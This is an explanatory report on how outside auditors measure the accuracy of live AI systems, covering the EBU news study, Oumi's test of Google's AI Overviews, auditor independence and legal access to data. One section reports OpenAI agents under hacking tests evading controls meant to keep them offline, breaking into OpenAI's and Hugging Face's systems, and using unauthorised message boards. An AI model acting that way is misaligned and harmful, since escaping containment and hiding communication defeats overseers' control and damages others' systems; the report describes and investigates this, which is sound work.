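# Independent testing of the accuracy of deployed AI systems

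## What an outside accuracy test of a live AI system is

An outside accuracy test measures how often an AI system that people already use gives correct answers. The person or organisation that runs the test, called the auditor, is independent of both the provider and the deployer. The provider is the company that makes the AI, such as OpenAI or Google. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or bank, that builds a provider's AI into its own service. The auditor asks the system questions or collects answers it gave real users, then compares the answers with reference data and counts the errors.

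Such a test differs from a search for failures because it counts. A screenshot of a chatbot giving absurd advice shows that the error can happen, and may be reason enough to fix it, but doesn't show how often it happens. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, separates "discovery" from "prevalence" for this reason. It says that a claim about prevalence needs a defined population of cases, a way of sampling from it and a denominator. An accuracy figure needs all three because it is a claim about prevalence.

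### The five parts of a test

Every such test has the same parts, whether or not its report lists them:

- A live system, meaning the product as users meet it on a stated date.
- A set of questions.
- A reference answer for each question. This is the answer that the auditor treats as correct, with its source and date.
- A way to obtain outputs from the system.
- A scoring rule, which turns each output into right, wrong or something in between. Human readers can apply it, or an LLM judge can: a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference answer.

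Accuracy is the share of the system's answers that agree with the reference answers, for a given set of questions and a given scoring rule. Changing the questions, the reference answers or the scoring rule can change the percentage even if the AI system stays the same.

In late May and early June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), their association, ran the project with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). One question was "Who is the Pope?" Francis had died in April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him in early May. ChatGPT still named Francis to the Finnish broadcaster Yle, and Copilot and Gemini did the same to Dutch broadcasters, according to *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025), a report from Hong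 Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK.

How serious this mistake is depends on the system being tested. A language model without web search has only its training data, and if those data end in early 2025, it has little basis for any answer but Francis. An assistant with search can read the day's news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion catalogue of errors, records that the source ChatGPT cited in its response to Yle contained the right answer.

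The wording of a question also affects the result. "Who became Pope in May 2025?" tells the assistant that the office has changed hands, which "Who is the Pope?" leaves it to find out. The broadcasters began each prompt by asking the assistant to use their own material where possible. Few members of the public would type this, and it may steer the assistant towards particular pages. The choice of questions matters as well, because an auditor could make an assistant look more accurate by choosing easier ones. Leaving sourcing problems aside, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?"

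Reference answers go out of date. An auditor using an answer key from January 2025 would still mark "Francis" correct as the name of the pope after his death that April, though for a couple of weeks there was no pope. The system's answers also vary, so asking a question once gives only one of several possible answers. The answer may depend on the language of the question (18 of the 22 broadcasters translated their questions), whether search is on, and what the assistant has stored about the account.

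The last part of the test is the scoring rule. A program that looks for the word "Leo" would pass an answer that mentions Leo XIII but calls Francis the current pope. The EBU instead had journalists rate each response on several criteria, with the options no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". Of the 2,709 responses they evaluated, 20% had a significant accuracy problem, 45% had a significant problem on at least one criterion, and 81% had a problem of any size. All three percentages describe the same responses, so anyone who quotes "the error rate" from this study needs to specify which one they mean.

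### Accuracy and its neighbours

Much of the gap between 20% and 45% comes from problems with sources. Groundedness is whether the sources an answer cites support what it says, regardless of whether the answer is true. If an assistant names Leo XIV as pope but links to a 2023 profile of Francis, its answer is true but unsupported. The EBU catalogue includes an answer that was supported but false. Asked what NATO does, Copilot said that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a 2023 story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but Sweden joined in 2024, and NATO had 32 members when Copilot answered. ChatGPT's reply about the Pope was both false and unsupported, since it contradicted its own source.

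A checker can judge groundedness by reading the cited page, without an answer key. This makes groundedness easier to test than accuracy, but it isn't a reliable substitute, because an inaccurate answer like the NATO one would pass.

An answer is complete if it includes what the user needs to avoid being misled. Palia and colleagues give the example of a security assistant that accurately summarises the scans it ran but has never scanned some of the most important machines. The EBU scored completeness separately, as "context", and found significant problems with it in 14% of responses.

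*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency as the proportion of prompts for which every repeated run selects the same answer, right or wrong. The researchers put multiple-choice questions to ChatGPT and its underlying model three times each, and in the least stable condition, 21% of the prompts got differing answers. A related measure, test–retest agreement, is how often the same question, asked again under the same conditions, gets the same score. The two measures can differ. For example, if an assistant is asked who the current pope is and answers Francis on Monday and Benedict XVI on Tuesday, its answer has changed but its score hasn't, because both answers are wrong.

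Finally, a system's measured accuracy depends on whether refusals are counted. If a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20, its accuracy is 75% without the refusals and 60% with them. Encarnación and colleagues left refusals out of accuracy and reported them separately, and the EBU also excluded them. This made little difference in either study (the EBU's had 17 refusals in 3,113 questions), but it would make a large difference for a medical chatbot that often refuses to answer.

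### The model and the product around it

A chatbot's name usually refers to both a model and a system. The model is the trained network that produces outputs. The system is the model plus everything around it that shapes the answer: hidden instructions from the provider, web search, memory of earlier conversations, filters, and routing that chooses which of several models handles a question. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) makes much the same distinction, using "AI models" for the components independent of deployment and "AI systems" for models situated in an application. The public uses the system through an interface, which is a website or an app. Software reaches a model through an API, a programming connection for sending queries and receiving outputs.

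Tests before release often use the model by itself, because a fixed model under fixed conditions is easy to test repeatedly, but the results may not hold for the product. Palia and colleagues argue that a product may inherit a model's tendency to fail but fail at a different rate from the one measured on the model. Search can correct an outdated fact or bring in a bad page, a filter can block a wrong answer, and faulty software downstream can corrupt a correct answer. For example, Palia and colleagues note that a clinical documentation tool may transcribe fluently and still save an incorrect dosage in the record. Accuracy can also depend on how people access the model, as Encarnación and colleagues found when they measured different accuracy for one OpenAI model through the ChatGPT website and through the API.

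For some purposes, it is better to test the bare model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a released product can hide what the model is capable of. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon therefore wants the safeguards off. An accuracy auditor wants to test everything that users get, including the safeguards.

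*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) warns that when a system is tested after release, harm can spread before anyone corrects the fault. Providers also keep adjusting models and the software around them, so a finding that was accurate when auditors made it may mislead within days or weeks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The broadcasters' percentages describe the assistants of mid-2025 and should not be used to describe today's.

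### Who counts as an outsider

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, uses the usual division of evaluations into first-party (in-house), second-party (contracted) and third-party (independent). It credits independent evaluators with wider expertise, freedom from conflicts of interest and quick responses to new problems.

Sources differ on who counts as an external auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a second-party audit as one done by a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency buying an AI product, or by someone the counterparty hires. It notes that some people would call a consultant on the company's payroll a "third party", though the payment may disqualify the work as external oversight. *AI auditing* (2024) classes any auditor with a contractual relationship with the company as internal, including the "independent auditors" of Article 37 of the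 Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Verma and colleagues, by contrast, list recognised audit firms among the external auditors. Because usage varies, knowing who paid for a published test and who could have stopped its publication is more useful than knowing whether it is labelled "independent" or "third-party".

An auditor in the strict sense depends on neither the provider nor the deployer, which excludes some competent testers. A hospital that checks a supplier's diagnostic software knows the setting better than any outsider, but it also has a reason to defend its purchase. Testers who are independent of the AI companies can still have a stake in the results. The EBU's members supply journalism that the assistants draw on, and in their report they call for publishers to have more control over that use. This doesn't make their ratings wrong, but it is a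 reason to let others check them.

### What the auditor can see

What an outside tester can see of a system depends on their level of access, and the standard terms for these levels come from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define them in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model uses to pick its next word. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the ability to train it further. What they call outside-the-box access covers documents such as source code, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results. Brundage and colleagues add system logs, which record what a deployed system did.

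Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about the model and time for the evaluation as separate dimensions, so these levels do not form a single ranking. An auditor can have a lot of one and little of another. Someone with black-box access and extensive logs may learn more about accuracy in daily use than someone with the weights and no record of what people ask.

Most outside accuracy tests rely on black-box access alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this the minimum that an audit needs, because it yields evidence about the specific system being audited. The results are certain to reflect how the system would behave in practice only if the auditor queries the same system as the public, in the same configuration, which the auditor has to check. The paper's claim that they are "guaranteed to be faithful" is therefore too strong. Casper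 and colleagues object that black-box access prevents an auditor from studying a component, such as an output filter, separately from the rest of the system. This makes it harder to explain wrong answers but is much less of an obstacle to counting them.

Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" only for work with deep access to non-public information, so an outside accuracy test would be a third-party evaluation in their terms. "Audit" is also used more loosely, and that use has a separate history.

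### From housing audits to chatbot answers

In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers applied the method to hiring, for instance by sending employers equivalent CVs under different names and comparing the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed similar audits of online platforms such as Google and YouTube, whose ranking software outsiders could not inspect. The approach then grew enough to warrant a book-length survey, also titled *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021).

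To show that a system is inaccurate, an auditor must know the right answers, so much of the work is preparing reference data. Discrimination audits can be done without those answers because they compare how one person is treated with how another is treated.

The methods of collection carried over more directly. Sandvig and colleagues described five designs. One is reading the platform's code, which they doubted would reveal much because complicated software is hard to predict without its data. In three others, the researchers query the platform themselves, using a script that sends repeated requests, fake accounts that imitate users, or recruited people who follow instructions. Fake accounts and recruited people produce what can be called replicated queries, which are questions that an auditor puts to the live system in the way a user would. A script produces them only if it is built to behave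 like a user. The scripts that Sandvig and colleagues describe need not be, since they may go through an API or send requests that a user would be unlikely to make. The broadcasters' 30 questions were replicated queries, apart from the unusual opening request.

In the remaining design, the auditor gathers information from people about their normal use of the platform, without interacting with the platform directly. The modern equivalent is the captured answer, which is an answer a real user received, saved for the auditor by the user's browser or in a log or screenshot. Sandvig and colleagues saw two main difficulties: recruiting a suitably varied sample of users and relying on their memories. Automatic recording reduces the reliance on memory but doesn't make a varied sample easier to recruit. People are also least willing to share the conversations in which a wrong answer could harm them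 most, such as those about health or money.

With replicated queries, the auditor can ask every system the same question on the same day and prepare the reference answers beforehand, but has to guess what people ask and how they phrase it. Captured answers remove that guesswork and reflect the user's own history and settings, but the auditor must then establish what the correct answer to each question was when the user asked it.

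## One test from start to finish: Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries, written by the company's Gemini models, that appear above the ordinary search results. In late 2025 and early 2026, a start-up called Oumi tested how often they were correct, at the request of The New York Times. The newspaper published its article in April 2026, and the Miami Herald ran it in syndication as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. A week later, Webb (2026) described Oumi's method on the company's behalf in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*.

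According to the article, Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after Google moved to Gemini 3. More than half of the correct answers in February linked to pages that didn't fully support them. The article also put the number of wrong answers at tens of millions an hour. Google replied that the study had "serious holes".

### From question to verdict

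Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI built to test language models and presented in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Each question, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno), has one short answer that shouldn't change over time. To make the set hard, the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. SimpleQA is useful to auditors because it includes reference answers.

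For each question, Oumi's software opened a browser, searched Google and expanded the Overview. Google tries to block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, which made collection harder. If no Overview appeared, the software waited a minute and searched again, several times if necessary. Few people would do this, so the test may include Overviews for questions that often don't get one. Google may also write a different Overview when a search is repeated, even seconds later, but Oumi scored only one per question.

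The software then took a screenshot, and a text-recognition model turned the image into text. Webb found this the most robust way to get the text, probably because Google periodically changes the code of its results page, which breaks software that looks for the text in a fixed place. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran into this problem when they collected 7,583 Overviews for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. With screenshots, however, a misread digit can make a correct date look like an error.

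Next, Oumi retrieved the passages that the Overviews cited as sources. Most links in an Overview lead to a particular passage on a web page. Oumi dropped any question whose Overview had another kind of link, such as one to a PDF, or cited a passage that the software couldn't find.

Two language models scored the Overviews. HallOumi++, which Oumi built, judged whether the cited passages supported each claim. GPT-5 checked only the answer to the question, comparing it with the SimpleQA answer. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an Overview that gave the right age at death for the baseball pitcher Dick Drago but the wrong date of death. If the question was about his age, that Overview counts as correct. The 91% is therefore the share of Overviews that answered the question correctly, and the share without any false statement may be lower.

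Last, people at Oumi checked a small sample of the verdicts by hand. On 25 correct Overviews, HallOumi made no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The percentage presumably refers to claims, about three per Overview, since 3% of 25 Overviews is less than one. The sample was too small to rule out an error rate of several per cent, and it contained no incorrect Overviews.

The Times described different kinds of errors. Google said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the next day. One of the Overview's three links led to a Facebook page that didn't give the date, another to a travel blog that was vague about it, and the third to a Wikipedia article that gave both years. In another case, the Overview found the right source but still got the answer wrong. It said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction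 into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the Hall's website, which lists him as an inductee.

### What the percentages are percentages of

The "4,326 searches" in the press coverage are all the questions in SimpleQA. Webb's charts show that the February results come from 1,609 Overviews, or 37% of the questions. Of those Overviews, 630 were correct with every claim supported, 842 were correct but had at least one unsupported claim, and 137 were wrong. The comparison between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 uses only the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable Overviews and sources in both rounds.

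| Overviews in Webb's charts | Number | Correct | Correct, all claims supported | Correct, some claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, all assessed | 1,609 | 91% | 39% | 52% |
| Gemini 2, matched questions | 158 | 89% | 52% | 37% |
| Gemini 3, matched questions | 158 | 94% | 38% | 56% |

Dropping Overviews whose sources Oumi couldn't retrieve makes sense for judging whether the sources support them. It wasn't necessary for judging correctness, because GPT-5 needed only the Overview and the reference answer. The 91% figure is too high if the dropped Overviews were less accurate than the rest, and too low if they were more accurate. For example, if Oumi dropped 2,000 Overviews and 80% of them were correct, accuracy across all 3,609 would be 85%. Webb gives no count for the 85% from October.

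The table also shows an error in the news coverage. The Miami Herald text describes the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, and other outlets repeated this. In Webb's chart they are shares of all 158 Overviews, correct or not. As shares of the correct ones, they are about 42% and 60%. Support still got worse, by roughly 30 of the 158 Overviews, so the correction changes the finding little. The improvement in accuracy on the same questions is less certain, because chance could explain a drop from about 17 wrong answers in the first round to about 9 in the second. Google may also have changed its search ranking or its instructions to the model between the rounds, so Gemini 3 may not account for all of the change in either measure.

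HallOumi++ labeled 67% of the 4,876 claims as supported, but only 39% of Overviews were both correct and fully supported. Much of this gap arises because one unsupported claim is enough to fail a whole Overview. If an Overview makes three claims and each independently has a 67% chance of being supported, all three will be supported only 30% of the time. An Overview with more claims would fail more often even if its claims were just as well sourced.

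Webb calls an Overview "trustworthy" if it is correct and fully supported. By that definition, 61% of the Overviews fail, which is hard to reconcile with the 50% in the title of Webb's post. The title probably refers to the 52% that were correct but had an unsupported claim.

### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The estimate of errors per hour starts from Google's March 2025 figure of more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. Nine percent of that is about 51 million. The estimate is right only if every search shows an Overview and Overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA.

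The first condition is false. Pew Research Center found an AI summary on 18% of the Google searches it studied in March 2025. By July 2026 the share was 43% according to the analytics company Similarweb, or 48% according to its competitor Semrush, as Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, allowed for this by assuming 50%, and arrived at 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 26 million an hour. Pew's 18% gives 9 million an hour and the July 2026 shares give 22 to 25 million, so only the more recent shares support "tens of millions".

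There is less evidence on the second condition. SimpleQA consists entirely of questions about obscure facts, whereas many people use Google to find a website, a shop or yesterday's score. Overviews do appear more often for searches phrased as questions. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 65% of the questions and 9.5% of the other searches. But many questions people ask Google call for advice or an explanation, and SimpleQA has none of these.

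With Overviews on 43% of searches, an error rate of 2% would mean about 5 million wrong answers an hour, and a rate of 15% about 37 million. Estimating the real rate requires a sample of the searches that produce Overviews, which only Google has. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026), David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, complains that Google disputes Oumi's figures but hasn't published comprehensive, independently verified figures of its own.

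### Google's objections and Oumi's replies

Google told Ortiz that the study "uses one AI to grade another on an old benchmark" that is full of errors, and that the questions don't reflect what people search for.

Wei and colleagues themselves estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have something wrong with them, such as ambiguous wording or two defensible answers. If 3% of Oumi's 1,609 questions were faulty and Oumi marked a good answer wrong on every one, correcting those marks would remove about 48 of its 137 errors and lower the error rate from 8.5% to 5.5%. Corrections could also raise the error rate, because an Overview that copies a mistake from a popular web page counts as correct if the question writers copied the same mistake.

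Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions (Haas, Yona and colleagues, *SimpleQA Verified*, 2025). Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points, and left readers to decide whether an auditor should test Google's product on Google's own dataset.

The point about independence is reasonable, but the similar scores don't show that the errors are harmless. Haas and colleagues tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's score as they cleaned the set. It rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as they removed conflicting answers and allowed ranges for numerical ones, then fell to 55.6 when they removed questions that all the leading models could answer, to keep the benchmark difficult. The scores on the original and cleaned sets are close partly because this last step offset much of the gain from the corrections.

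The objection about representativeness is stronger, and Oumi's reply doesn't answer it. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz the objection was "somewhat valid" but defended Oumi's choice to test through the ordinary search page. But Google's preferred alternative has the same weakness, because its questions also come from SimpleQA.

It is unclear whether the choice of questions makes Overviews look more or less accurate. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* argues that questions selected because a model failed on them will produce more failures. But those models were answering from memory, and an Overview can look things up. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 answers, so many of the questions are hard to answer from memory but easy to answer with a search. This is consistent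 with Google's own testing, which found Gemini 3 incorrect 28% of the time. The company said that Overviews do better because they draw on search results. Everyday questions about symptoms or money may be easier than SimpleQA questions for a model working from memory, but harder for one that can search.

Oumi defended using one AI to grade another by saying that it had checked the judges by hand and that the practice is universal, including at Google. This defense is mostly convincing for grading correctness. Deciding whether a text contains "Michio Sugeno" is not difficult, and when Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, they disagreed with their automatic grader on two. Overviews are wordier than the answers SimpleQA asks for, and Haas and colleagues noticed that extra information can confuse such a grader, so the error rate for grading Overviews may be somewhat higher.

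The remaining accuracy result is narrower than the headline but still useful. In February 2026, about one in twelve of the Overviews that Oumi could check gave the wrong answer to an obscure factual question, or perhaps one in eighteen if the benchmark's errors all counted against Google. This can't be converted into an error rate for Google searches in general. It also doesn't show whether people would have done better without Overviews because, as The Decoder points out, Oumi didn't test what they would have learned from the ordinary results.

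### Did the sources support the answers?

The findings on support are harder to interpret, because Oumi couldn't see what text Google had given Gemini. It assumed that Gemini had the cited passages and the title and address of each page. Gemini may also have had the rest of the page, or pages that the Overview didn't link to. This makes no difference to a reader who checks an answer by following the link to the cited passage, but it does matter for Webb's statement that a third of the claims were "hallucinated". That word suggests that Gemini made them up, but some may have come from text that Oumi never saw.

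Two later studies measured support in other ways. Xu and colleagues compared claims with the full text of the cited pages. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) did this for health questions, using the public version of Oumi's HallOumi.

| Study | Questions | Text checked | Judge | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | SimpleQA | Cited passages | HallOumi++ | 67% |
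| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of all cited pages | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Full text of pages cited for that statement | Public HallOumi | 47%, or 57% after correction for the judge's errors |

The 89% is consistent with Oumi's passages often leaving out support that was elsewhere on the page. But Agnoli and colleagues also read whole pages and found less support than Oumi did, so the questions and the judge must matter too. They compared HallOumi with human coders on 100 statements, and the two agreed on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders classified the statement as supported by the source and HallOumi classified it as unsupported. HallOumi++ is a newer model and may be less strict, but if it tends to reject statements that human coders would accept, the true figure for Oumi's Overviews is higher than 67%.

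Agnoli and colleagues also found no relation between how well an Overview's sources supported it and its score on criteria written by physicians. Oumi's results do show some connection. Sources supported about 68% of the claims in correct Overviews, compared with roughly half of those in incorrect ones. Even so, most of the unsupported claims were in Overviews that had answered the question correctly.

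Oumi has a commercial interest in this part of the study. It sells tools for building models like HallOumi, and Webb's post offers new users free credits to try them. A finding that a third of Google's claims lack support is good advertising for technology that detects unsupported claims. The Times, like the broadcasters in the EBU's study, also has a stake, because it competes with Overviews for readers. SimpleQA is public, so another auditor could repeat the accuracy test on today's Overviews. But Oumi had not released HallOumi++ when Webb described the study, so outsiders could not rerun the judge that produced the 67% figure.

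## Independence, legal permission and access

Google did not commission Oumi's test of AI Overviews, choose its questions or control what The New York Times published about it. Doing any of these would have let Google improve the published result without making AI Overviews more accurate.

Payment is the most familiar threat to an auditor's independence. An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it, and free accounts and computing count as payment too. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial relationships with the companies they assess. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing organizations and the companies they audit.

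A company that chooses the test questions can choose ones its system answers well. Even if it only sees the questions in advance, it may be able to raise its score by correcting the system's answers to them without improving its other answers.

A company's veto over publication distorts the public record even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of questions wrong and ten auditors each ask it 100 questions. Their results will range from about 5% to 15% by chance alone. If the company allows only the three most favourable results to be published, the public will see an average error rate of about 7%. Letting the company point out factual errors before publication is different, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it, provided that the auditor decides what to change.

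The auditor may also want a particular result, as Oumi and the broadcasters might. A publisher suing an AI company would have an even clearer reason to want a high error rate. These interests matter less if the auditor publishes enough for others to repeat the test.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this definition would include a colleague from another department, so it is too weak for an outside test.

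### An investigation on the company's terms

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then gave access to researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what a company can control when it grants access, although the investigation was not an accuracy test.

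Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed in advance to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

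OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, but its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except a general account of the scope and terms.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call this the only external investigation of the breach. They add that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The reporting requirement covers "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

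METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free API credits. Most of the credits presumably went on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that METR used to read transcripts too long for three people to get through. Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack. METR also acknowledged that its staff knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but a statement that METR took no payment would not have told readers about this pressure.

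In return, the investigators got records that no one could have found from outside. These were about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps and asked for more, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 from a broader search, some of them already in the first set.

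An auditor who only wants to count wrong answers needs much less access. Oumi and the broadcasters used the public versions of the products, so no company could limit their questions or dates. It therefore makes sense to collect answers through the public product before asking the provider for internal records, such as logs of what people ask. If the provider refuses, the auditor still has the count of wrong answers but can't explain it as fully. Collecting answers first also gives the provider less opportunity to recognise the auditor's account and treat it differently.

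### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge an auditor's independence only if the report gives them the facts. For an accuracy test, it should state:

- who commissioned and paid for the test, and any free credits, accounts or computing from the provider;
- what the auditor and its funders sell, and whether they compete with the provider, have a contract with it or are suing it;
- who chose the questions, and whether the provider saw them before the test;
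- whether the auditor used the website, the app, the API or special access, with what kind of account, and whether the provider knew;
- when the auditor collected the answers, and which later changes to the product would make the result out of date;
- who could change, delay or stop publication, what they removed, and whether the removals affect the conclusions;
- what the provider objected to, and what the auditor changed in response;
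- where others can get the questions, answers and scores, or why they can't.

METR's report has a good model for the item on removals. METR states at the front that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

### Testing without permission

The usual obstacle to testing a public chatbot is the contract every user accepts. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit "automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output" (the system's answers) and bypassing rate limits or protective measures. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit using bots and scripts unless the user has an API key or explicit permission. OpenAI's *Business terms* allow business customers to extract data only as permitted through the APIs.

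An auditor who keeps to the terms can either automate tests through the API, which most of the public doesn't use, or test the website by hand. The choice matters because a model's accuracy can differ between the two, as Encarnación and colleagues found. Testing thirty questions by hand is manageable, but all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, at two minutes each, would take one person 144 hours for a single run on one system.

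Other clauses in OpenAI's terms affect tests that use accounts to imitate different users, because they require accurate registration details and forbid sharing an account. The terms also require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case" before relying on it, but do not allow them to do this with a script.

The most likely penalty is losing the account. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend users who breach its terms, says it will make reasonable efforts to warn them first, and accepts appeals. A suspension during a test can bias the result as well as delay it. For example, if questions about drugs trigger the suspension, those questions are the most likely to go unanswered.

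Breaking a contract is not normally a crime, but researchers in the United States have long worried that violating a website's terms of service might be one under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Sandvig and other researchers, who wanted to test job sites for discrimination using fake profiles, went to court over this, and in 2020 a federal district court held that doing so is not by itself a crime under the Act. Two years later the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing charges under the Act for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

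The policy may not help someone checking whether a chatbot knows when a museum opened, because that person is not looking for a security flaw. But typing ordinary questions into a public website is also very different from hacking. The legal risk is probably greater for an auditor who bypasses a technical barrier, such as a CAPTCHA. Other countries have their own computer-misuse laws.

Privacy law matters most when the auditor collects real users' conversations. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be specific and informed, and people must be able to withdraw it. Health information requires explicit consent or another exception in the law. One user's consent doesn't cover other people mentioned in the conversation. A woman who asks a chatbot about her father's diagnosis can agree to share her own data, but the auditor must either remove her father's data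 or find another legal basis for keeping it. The GDPR also restricts what a provider may hand over from its logs, but users can request a copy of their own data and pass it on. The auditor can avoid most of these problems by writing its own questions, unless they ask about private individuals.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a commitment not to punish testers who follow certain rules. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, few had done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for independent evaluation. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*, researchers behind the proposal had reviewed seven leading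 developers and found that none fully protected outside research. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, the closest thing to an industry standard (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise to take no legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers who face claims from others. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. A bank that adopts it may therefore be unable to authorise tests of another company's model behind its chatbot.

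OpenAI and Anthropic have their own programmes, but these are poorly suited to testing accuracy. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and decides which of them to use, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That is reasonable for a security flaw, where one demonstration is enough, but an auditor measuring accuracy has to keep asking questions after the first wrong answer.

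In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still urging governments and developers to create safe harbours that would protect only auditors who follow established good practice. For now, American testers rely mainly on companies' promises and prosecutors' restraint.

### Rights of access under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These already include Google Search. The European Commission added ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

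The Act gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12) lets researchers at non-profit organisations use data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. Article 40(4) lets researchers request internal data once a national regulator has vetted them. Under both, the research must concern "systemic risks" such as harm to elections, public health or media pluralism. A study of false voting dates or drug doses could qualify, but a study of how accurately AI Overviews state baseball players' ages would be less likely to.

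The European Commission has ruled against X, formerly Twitter, over researchers' access to public data. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that platforms may not ban scraping by contract or use prices to restrict research. The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk". Under the same reasoning, researchers who qualify could be exempt from OpenAI's ban on automated extraction.

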